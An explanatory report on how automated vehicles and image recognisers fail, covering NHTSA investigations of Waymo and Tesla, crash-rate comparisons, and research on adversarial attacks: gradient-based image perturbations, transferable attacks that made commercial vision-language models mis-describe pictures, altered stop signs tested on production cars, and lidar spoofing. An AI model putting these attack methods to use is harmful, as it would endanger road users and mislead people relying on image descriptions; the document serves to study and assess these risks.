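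Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall on 10 December. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after the update, so on 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The later incidents show that the update was not a complete fix, but they do not show that it made the cars worse, because Waymo's fleet was growing and people were watching for violations.

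The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents during the 2025 school year. In one, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

In the Austin case, the car had evidently detected something to stop for. It could have stopped just because a large vehicle was in the way, without recognising that the arm and the lights meant "wait". Even then, a person could have corrected it. So the failure was in the decision, which a human may have helped to make. The cause of the remaining incidents is still unknown, and finding it is one of the query's stated aims.

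Tesla's FSD is under a similar investigation for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA counted 58 incidents when it opened the case in 2025, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) separates the ability to detect signals, signs and lane markings from the ability to respond to them.

### Are these systems safer than human drivers?

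A list of crashes cannot show whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, because human drivers crash too. In a presentation for NHTSA, Espeland (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, and stated that the figures support no safety claims. A comparison needs the number of miles driven, a consistent definition of a crash and similar roads.

Tesla's reported safety advantage for Full Self-Driving (FSD) depends on the baseline. Cars with FSD on travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, meaning one that set off an airbag, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles, so it claims roughly seven times fewer collisions. But the US average includes old cars without automatic braking. Teslas driven manually with such safety features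 on went about 2.1 million miles per major collision, so cars with FSD on went 2.4 to 2.7 times as far.

Even this narrower comparison may make FSD look safer than it is if people use it on easier roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Tesla crashes once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 80% of FSD miles are on highways, FSD has 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 crashes per million miles. If only 20% of manual miles are on highways, manual driving has 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85. FSD looks more than twice as safe, although it is no safer on either kind of road. Drivers who take over when the weather turns bad would make FSD look safer still. And since a person supervises FSD, its figures measure the driver and the software together.

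Crash counts also depend on what companies know and how they define a driving system's involvement. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post. In its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the last 15 seconds before impact. Without such a rule, a crash would not be counted if the system handed control back one second before impact.

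Waymo has the stronger case because no driver is there to correct the software. The company compares its crashes per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, which removes much of the problem with road types, and it reports far fewer injuries. The human estimates are uncertain because people don't report many minor crashes to the police, so Waymo has to adjust for them. Serious crashes are harder to miss, but they are also rare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average drivers would have two or three deaths over Waymo's 200 million miles. One death more or less would change that rate by about 40%.

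A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a specific fault. NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries when it opened the first school-bus investigation. If a Waymo robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the trip adds to the company's total mileage but not to its crash count.

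## How can an image be altered to fool a recogniser?

Glare and fog cause recognition errors by accident, but an attacker can also search for image changes that cause them. This search is often easy, because the calculations used to train a network can also be used to find changes that fool it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example". They computed changes, hardly visible to a person, that made a network mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly. In the usual formal definition, x is the original picture, f is the network and ε (epsilon) is a small limit. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if no pixel in it differs from x by more than ε, a person would still label it correctly, and f(x′) is wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack, which is usually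 harder, has to produce a label the attacker chose, such as a speed limit sign in place of a stop sign.

Most of the experiments behind the basic methods date from 2013 to 2019 and used networks far weaker than today's. The success rates from those experiments are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods.

### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how each pixel affects the loss and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

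η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η (eta) is the change to add to the picture x, θ (theta) is the network's weights, y is the picture's correct label and J is the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, has one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so almost every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

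A toy recogniser shows why such small changes are enough. It has 1,000 inputs, half with a weight of +0.1 and half with −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above 0. Suppose a picture scores 0.6. The attacker subtracts 0.01 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every input with a negative weight. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score, so the 1,000 changes together take off 1.0, and the score falls to −0.4. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, each has moved by only a hundredth of its range.

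Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. This is why a network can perform well on a grainy photograph and still fail on an altered one that looks cleaner.

In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A photograph has far more than 1,000 inputs, so each one can change by less. Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel value in a photograph by about one step of the 256 in an ordinary image file, and this changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. On handwritten digits they used a much larger change, a quarter of the full brightness range, but people can still read the digits. One network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

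### Many small steps

The gradient describes how the loss behaves right at the original picture. After a large step the best direction may be different, so a stronger attack takes small steps and recalculates the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard case for this method, called projected gradient descent:

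xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The picture after t steps is xᵗ, and α (alpha) is the size of each step. Π is a correction that brings any change to a pixel that is larger than the limit back to the limit. In one set-up, the limit was 8 brightness levels out of 255 and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels. Seven steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 14 levels, so the correction holds the change at 8.

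Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinary digit recogniser whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a one-step attack. The difference between one step and many is easier to see in networks trained on altered pictures, a defence called adversarial training. One such network labelled 87.3% of small colour photographs correctly, but 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step attack.

Mądry and colleagues also started the attack from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The final losses were all close together, so an attacker does not need a lucky starting point. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

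### Fooling a model the attacker has never seen

Both methods need the gradient, and calculating it requires the network's weights, which car makers and app companies normally keep secret. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because Szegedy and colleagues found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training pictures, an effect called transfer. An attacker can therefore download a public model, make an adversarial example on it and try that example on the secret model.

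To measure how well an attack on one network transfers to others, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks to read digits and combined their decisions. Images made to fool all twelve at once caused the combined system to make errors 91.1% of the time, and images made to fool just one of them still caused errors 87.9% of the time. But the twelve networks had the same design and training data, and transfer tends to be weaker when the attacker's model differs more from the target. Attackers can compensate by making one image that fools several public models, in the hope that it will also fool the target.

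### Altering a real object

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. When an attacker alters a real object instead, the angle, distance and light vary. An alteration depends on thousands of small changes lining up with the network's weights, and turning the object a little can destroy that alignment. Researchers saw this in early tests, and some concluded that real systems might be safe.

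Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round the problem by including the variation in the search. They did not look for the change that worked best on one view. They looked for the one with the best average over many simulated conditions:

maximise the average over t of log P(target label | t(x′))

Each t is one set of conditions, such as a rotation, a distance, a lighting level and some camera noise, and t(x′) is what the camera would record under those conditions. Suppose one alteration gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each of nine other angles, while another gives it 0.80 from all ten. The averages are about 0.11 and 0.80, so the search keeps the second alteration even though it is less effective from the front.

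Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier output "rifle". In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier output "rifle" in 82, some other wrong label in 16 and a kind of turtle in 2. A baseball meant to be classified as espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled correctly. An alteration that survives rotation, movement and changes of size has to be larger, and so easier to see, than one that survives rotation alone.

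Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed sticker without trying to hide it. They optimised its average effect across many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, worked far less well. The sticker contains the features that most strongly raise the network's score for "toaster", and these need not look like a toaster to a person.

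The researchers had access to the weights of the classifier used in the demonstration. On a phone app from another developer, the sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not designed it for that app or adjusted the colours for printing, so a determined attacker might make a more effective one. Conditions on a table also differ greatly from those beside a road, where a moving car's camera would capture the sticker from changing distances.

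### Detectors and description models

Brown and colleagues suspected that their sticker worked partly because a classifier gives only one label per picture. The banana was still in view, but the evidence for a toaster was stronger. They expected an object detector to report a toaster where the sticker was and still find everything else, but they did not test this.

To make a detector report an object that isn't there, an attacker needs only one box to score above the confidence threshold. Hiding a real object is harder, because a detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes around it. If 30 boxes around a pedestrian score above a threshold of 0.5 and the attack pushes 29 of them below it, the detector still reports the pedestrian. In a vehicle, the attack also has to keep working over successive frames, because a tracker can retain an object that the detector briefly misses.

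In newer detectors, a sticker may affect more than the part of the picture it covers. In a vision transformer, every patch's vector takes in information from all the others, so a sticker beside a pedestrian could in principle lower the detector's score for the pedestrian.

A description model writes sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. The attacker therefore picks a whole target sentence and alters the image to make each word more probable, given the words before it. The loss is the sum of the words' negative log probabilities. The opening words matter most because the rest of the description depends on them.

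Attacking only the image encoder takes fewer resources. The attacker alters a picture of a monkey until the encoder's vectors for it resemble those for a baseball player. The language model receives only the vectors, so it writes a fluent description of the wrong scene. The attacker doesn't need access to the language model, only to an encoder similar enough to the target's for the change to work on both, and CLIP and related encoders are public.

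The description also has to be wrong in the way the attacker wanted, whatever the user asks. An alteration made for "What is in this picture?" may fail when the question is "What colour is the animal?", whereas a classifier always does the same task. Scoring is also less exact than for a classifier, because testers must decide how closely a description has to match the target to count as a success. This makes success rates from different papers hard to compare.

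### Why are networks so easy to fool?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks can be fooled because they are too close to linear. Engineers build them mostly from linear parts because those are easy to train, so small changes add up much as they do in the toy recogniser. The one-step attack treats the loss as a straight line, so its success supports this explanation. A comparison with a very non-linear network, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned, also supports it. That network misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was just 1.2%. It was also a much poorer recogniser in general.

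Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation of why altered images fool networks, using small networks. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and are linear within each one. If the explanation were exactly right, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many regions between them, usually more than along a random change of the same size. On average, the gradient along the way differed by more than 250% from the gradient at the original image. Networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones.

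This refutes the strict version but not a looser one, because the attack does not need an accurate gradient. If it gets the direction right for only 600 of the toy recogniser's 1,000 inputs and wrong for the other 400, the score still moves by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, about six times as much as a random change typically would. The looser version is also consistent with resistant networks being more linear, because the toy recogniser is fragile due to the size of its weights. With weights of 0.01, the same attack would move the score by 0.1.

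Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes carry real information. Pictures contain faint patterns that go with certain labels but that people do not use. A network learns these patterns along with ears and tails, just as it can learn grass as evidence for a cow. An attacker can change the faint patterns while leaving the ears and tails as they were.

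"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered each training picture very slightly until a network gave it some other label, then recorded that wrong label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the alterations only exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

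The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% and normal training 95.3%. In a harsher version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It could have learned what a cat looks like only from the faint pattern that the attack had added.

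The same idea explains transfer, because networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled set, and adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from it.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite some, built by another researcher, that contain no useful pattern and do not transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that the patterns came from networks trained on labelled pictures, and asks whether they are useful in any wider sense. Even if they are useful only to such networks, most recognisers in the 2019 experiments were of that kind, so the attack would still work.

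A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that a network represents more features than it has room for. One well-known classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. It cannot give every class a direction of its own, so the directions overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. The network's reading of feature j is

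aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is how active the feature really is, the sum runs over all the other features i, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how far two directions overlap. Say that 50 unrelated features each overlap with "speed limit sign" by 0.1. In an ordinary picture, three of them might be active at 0.2, which adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 50 adds 1.0, and the network reads a speed limit sign that isn't there. It is the toy recogniser's arithmetic again, with features instead of pixels.

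Stevinson and colleagues studied small artificial networks for which they could calculate the best attack in advance, and the usual search found attacks that closely matched it. Transfer of attacks between two such networks rose from 5% to 98% as their features became more similarly arranged. The researchers found the same signs in image classifiers, though these were small and most had an artificial bottleneck to force features to overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference between features in ordinary models as in attack-resistant ones. This is consistent with interference making the ordinary models vulnerable, but doesn't show that it does.

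Stevinson and colleagues say that overlap is enough to cause the weakness but is not the only possible cause. The mislabelled-picture experiment is still the most convincing evidence, because it confirmed a prediction that sounded absurd. It explains what the alterations contain, while the near-linear and overlap accounts explain why tiny alterations are enough, so all three explanations could be right.

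### How easily are current models fooled?

Vision-language models have far more weights and training data than the networks of 2017, but altered pixels can still fool them. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a change that people cannot see made Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, describe a military tank as an ambulance. The paper tested the attack on a hard task, making the model describe one randomly chosen picture as another. With larger changes, this worked on Granite more than 45% of the time. On Phi-3.5-Vision, another small open model, it worked about 2% of the time at every size of change. Phi may be much more robust, or this attack may just suit it badly. Finding out would require attacks designed for Phi.

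Commercial models are a better test of what an ordinary attacker can do, since outsiders don't have the weights. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports results for M-Attack, an earlier method that alters pictures using public models and relies on them fooling other models too. M-Attack produced the attacker's chosen description for 66% of pictures on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 65% on GPT-4o, 53% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52% on the open Qwen3-VL-8B. The rates were lower on two newer models, 42% for Gemini 3 Flash and 34% for GPT-5-mini.

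Newer models may therefore be harder to fool, but the evidence is limited. The rates are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 pictures. If so, the gap between the two Gemini models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini is probably too large to be. A model that resists an old attack may also be fooled by a newer one. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) confirms that plain transfer works less well on commercial models, because they differ more from the public model used to make the picture. Its improved attack, which also draws on several public models at once, beat earlier methods on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

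The wrong descriptions can be quite specific. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), GPT-4o described an altered picture of a monkey as a baseball player preparing to pitch, and Gemini 2.0 described a box as a person launching a kite. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate success, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. The researchers also compressed the altered pictures as JPEG files and reduced the number of colour levels, and the attack still worked better than two older ones. Apps and websites routinely compress photographs, but that alone evidently can't be relied on to remove an attack.

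All of these attacks change pixel values in an image file. They suit an attacker who posts a picture online, where other people's apps will describe it. If an app describes a monkey as a baseball player, a blind reader can't see the picture to notice the mistake. The attacks are much less useful against someone photographing a tin in their own kitchen, because the attacker has no access to that file and would have to alter the tin.

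## Do attacks on road perception work against real vehicles?

Researchers have shown many times that an altered object can fool a recognition model. They have tested attacks on production vehicles far less often, and those attacks have mostly failed. An attacker can deceive a passing car only by changing something its sensors will pick up, and the car then has many frames, and often several modules, in which to correct the mistake.

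### The altered stop signs of 2018

The best-known experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. They used a gradient-based search to design changes to real stop signs, allowing for different distances and viewing angles. To a person, the altered signs looked like stop signs with graffiti on them. A classifier labelled them as speed limit signs in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

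Those figures come from a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves and whose weights they knew. It received pictures already cropped to the sign, so it didn't have to find the sign in a street scene, and no car acted on its output. An attack on a car in traffic would have to work against a detector the attacker doesn't know, and keep working as the sign grows larger in the picture. Even then, the rest of the vehicle's software might correct the error.

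### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on cars from major brands. They chose RP₂ (credited in their talk slides to Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE, the three methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. All three are hiding attacks, which keep a system from detecting a sign that is there. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On research models, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as often as the originals and the third worked more often.

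The researchers designed each attack on two public detectors. They had no access to the cars' software, and most real attackers wouldn't either. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 for the tests. To protect the makers, they reveal only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both.

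The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The researchers drove each car towards a sign at 5 mph and counted the attack as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. They repeated every test three times.

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The altered signs had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign type. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs. Both involved the stop sign and the only car that recognised both types of sign. Altered speed limit signs never fooled that car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

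The published transfer rates didn't predict which attacks would work. RP₂ had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but it fooled the car when the researchers designed it using one of the public detectors. SIB fooled the car only when they designed it using the other detector. FTE had a reported rate of 89.8%, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, but it fooled none of the four cars.

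The average is a poor guide to the risk for any one car. Two of the six attacks on the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition worked, and they worked every time. An attacker could rent the same model, try published attacks until one succeeded, and then expect it to work on other cars with the same software. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high to be a minimum because it includes the sales of all five brands on their list, although they tested only four. Leaving out the untested brand lowers the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. They also tested only one model from each brand, and a manufacturer may use different software in its other models.

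The experiment measured what the car displayed, which most drivers use only as a reminder. A driver who sees the stop sign through the windscreen will still stop. The attack matters more if the driver relies on the display or the car adjusts its speed to the signs it detects.

### Why one clear view can defeat an attack

Wang and colleagues also found that many cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They displayed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's original location. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker normally keeps a lost object for a few seconds at most, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed that location.

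For a car like this, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach. Suppose an altered sign escapes detection in 90% of frames, and the car has 30 frames in which to see it. If the frames were independent, the chance that the car would miss the sign in all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so their results are not independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. An attack that works at every distance in nine out of ten equally common kinds of light hides the sign on 90% of trips. If it instead fails at one distance in all kinds of light, it never hides the sign for a whole trip, because every car passes through that distance and detects the sign there.

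The measurements look more like the second case. Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors against the research detectors they were designed to fool. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign, by distance. The last row is their estimate of how often the sign would stay hidden from a system that keeps detected signs in memory.

| Distance to the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
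|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| With memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly from 20 metres or more, but a car that gets within 10 metres will probably detect it. FTE fails at 15 to 20 metres.

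The estimate in the last row comes from this formula:

P(hidden) = ∏ fᵢ^(d / (n × v × t))

Here fᵢ is the attack's success rate in stretch i of the road, n is the number of stretches, d is the distance from which the system can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the system needs to register a sign. The car covers v × t metres in that time, so the system has d / (v × t) chances to register the sign. For RP₂ over 30 metres at 30 mph, the formula gives about 2% if t is half a second and about 15% if t is one second. Wang and colleagues averaged over three speeds and many values of t to get 6.6%.

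A faster car gets fewer chances to detect a sign, so the formula implies that hiding attacks work better at road speed. At 5 mph a car has six times as many chances as at 30 mph. The low speed of the rooftop test therefore made it harder to hide the sign, although the bright, steady light may have helped the attacks.

Sign memory probably doesn't explain why most of the attacks on the four cars failed. The only car the attacks fooled had this memory, and they never fooled the one car without it, most likely because they didn't transfer to its detector.

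Memory helps an appearing attack, which makes a system report a sign that isn't there, because the attack needs to work only once. If an attack succeeds half the time and the car gets five independent chances, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3%, of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%. Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to SIB, which comes in both versions, and got average success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing across six research models it was not designed for. However, they did not try appearing attacks on the four cars. Among the earlier studies they list, only two had tested either kind of attack on a commercial vehicle, each on one vehicle model.

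### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack on a self-driving car has to change how the car moves. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks could do this to three complete driving agents, programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from a public research competition and drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. None of them is known to run in a real vehicle. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's image network but nothing about the rest of its software, and could place one printed patch in the simulated scene.

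The researchers first tried to make the agents stop for no reason. All three agents stopped and failed to complete their routes, and TCP did so in each of three trials. Two other patches had no effect on TCP: one of random noise, and an adversarial one designed without accounting for how the simulator's lighting changes colours.

The researchers then tried to steer the agents off course, either into the opposite lane on a straight road or straight ahead where they should have turned right. At first every patch failed. The study gives details for two agents, TCP and NEAT. In both, the patch changed the image network's proposed direction but hardly changed the steering command. Both agents compare the network's proposed path with the next point on the route, which they get from satellite positioning. If the two differ too much, the agent ignores the network and steers towards the route point.

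The researchers confirmed this by replacing TCP's proposed direction with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off the rule, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT kept turning correctly even without the rule. The researchers think its controller, which converts the proposed path into steering, smoothed out the change. They calculated that TCP's rule makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

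The stopping attack probably carried over so well partly because these agents had no comparable check on braking. A route point shows where the car should go, so it can expose a false turn, but it doesn't show whether a pedestrian is in the way. A rule that cancelled unexplained braking could also cancel braking for a real person. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make an automated car stop than swerve. Stopping is usually less dangerous, though not on a fast road with traffic close behind.

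These results come from two locations in one simulated town, and the researchers designed each patch using images from the place where they tested it. They also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors. All three agents relied on cameras for their view of the road, while newer entries in the competition tend to add lidar.

The modules that come after perception don't always correct its errors. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues ran three kinds of path-predicting network live in an Audi Q8, without letting them control the car. When they slightly altered the numbers describing the car's own motion, the lane and nearby vehicles, the end of the predicted path moved by up to about 8 metres. An attacker would need access to the car's internal data to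 make these changes, so the experiment tests what happens after perception has already failed.

### Newer attacks and the evidence behind them

Attack methods have improved since those Wang and colleagues tested. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents camouflage for a whole car. Earlier camouflage targeted detectors that process one image at a time. The new design targets networks that combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, an approach many current vehicles use. It interferes with the features in the bird's-eye grid, which several later tasks share.

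The researchers applied the camouflage to a full-size Audi and recorded it from different distances and angles. On average, the networks missed the camouflaged car in 51.18% of the views in which they had detected it in normal paint. The attacker did not use these networks' weights, but the unseen object detectors were variants of the one used to design the camouflage, and attacks transfer more easily between similar models than to a manufacturer's private model. The test also used recorded images, whereas a moving car would capture many more views, and its tracker could continue to follow the vehicle through some missed detections.

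Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed a patch on two detectors at once so that it would transfer better to others. On a standard set of photographs, three detectors had an average score of 28.3 with the patch and 54.2 with a plain grey patch, which was a useful comparison because any patch hides part of the object. The score is mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and object classes. They also printed the patch and filmed it in real scenes, where they report high success rates but give only example pictures and no figure. The study did not test any vehicle's own software.

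These limits are typical of the field. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found that only 15 included real-world tests, and even fewer tested their attacks in varied weather. The studies without real-world tests relied entirely on simulators or recorded data. Even a real-world test may only involve photographing a real object and running a research model on the pictures, as in the camouflage study.

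The review also found that researchers often attack cameras without knowing the model's internals, whereas most attacks on lidar and radar assume full knowledge of the system. Almost all the studies measure immediate errors, such as a missed car. Khan and colleagues found no studies of attacks that make perception worse over time, for example by gradually corrupting a sensor's calibration.

### False lidar returns

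A lidar measures distance by timing reflected light, so an attacker can falsify its measurements by sending light pulses of their own. If a false pulse reaches the sensor 0.1 microseconds before the real reflection, the object seems 15 metres closer than it is. False pulses can also make the sensor detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one. The difficulty is hitting a small sensor on a moving car with pulses that it can't distinguish from its own.

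Early studies avoided much of this difficulty by working at short range and low speed, mostly with one older lidar model. Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. They found that earlier assumptions about what an attacker could do did not always hold for newer sensors, some of which vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. They also found a way to hide objects from newer sensors.

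At the same conference in 2025, Sato's group reported attacks that began as far as 110 metres from a car driving at 60 km/h. The attacks made an object vanish from the lidar data at least 96% of the time until the car was about 20 metres from it. A car braking hard from that speed needs about 17 metres to stop, so almost no time would remain to react. The group also tested a vehicle running a widely used driving program, so the study is some of the strongest evidence that a perception attack can work under realistic conditions.

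The attack required some knowledge of how the sensor scans and specialised equipment that could follow the car, so it is much harder to carry out than attaching something to a sign. The result also applies only to the lidar, and a car with cameras and radar could still detect the object.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

Sensor fusion should make deception harder, because an attacker has to deal with more than one kind of measurement. But only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attack a fused system, and in some of those the attacker tampers with just one sensor. The review includes a few exceptions, such as an experiment in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together.

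An attacker can sometimes exploit one sensor's weakness to make false data from another look consistent. A camera measures direction well and distance poorly. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, an attacker could add lidar points that look like a car 30 metres away in the same direction. Projected onto the camera image, the false car is 4/3 as wide and 4/3 as high as the real one. If the two boxes share the same centre, their intersection over union is 9/16, or 0.56. A late-fusion system with a threshold of 0.5 would match the false car to the real one in the image and treat the match as confirmation of the false distance, which the camera never measured. Khan and colleagues describe a published attack of this kind, the frustum attack, in which the false lidar data stay consistent with the camera image.

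They also simulated an attack of their own by pasting a photograph of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and adding a matching cluster of lidar points in the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

The experiment shows that a real person's photograph and realistic lidar points can fool a detector, but this is hardly surprising. The hard part is producing both from the roadside. An attacker would have to project a convincing image into the camera and false points into the lidar within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, despite sunlight, distance and the camera's filters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they left these obstacles out. They also show only one example and do not report what happened when they falsified only one sensor. The pasted photograph may have contributed little,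 because they list the detector, PointPillars, elsewhere as working on lidar points.

### Crashes and ordinary vandalism

Investigators do not appear to have publicly attributed any crash on a public road to an adversarial example or to false sensor signals. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, and do not link any of them to an attack. The investigations into Tesla, comma.ai and Waymo described earlier also concern accidental failures.

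This is only moderate evidence that such attacks don't happen. A car that misses an altered sign would leave much the same record as a car that misses an ordinary one, and an attacker could remove the altered sign before anyone examined it. False lidar pulses leave nothing at the scene. To detect an attack, investigators would need the vehicle's raw sensor data and a reason to suspect one. But an attack that caused repeated crashes at one place would probably attract attention.

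Attackers also have simpler methods. Removing or covering a stop sign requires no knowledge of neural networks, and it affects every driver who doesn't know the junction. In 1996, three teenagers died in Florida when they drove through a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for taking the sign, but an appeals court later overturned the convictions. In 2023, activists in San Francisco used ordinary street objects to immobilise driverless taxis.

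Computing an adversarial pattern is not very expensive. Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor for their camouflage. The larger expense is getting hold of a particular car to test whether the pattern works on it. Even then, the attack may affect only one model's recognition of stop signs, as it did on the parking roof.

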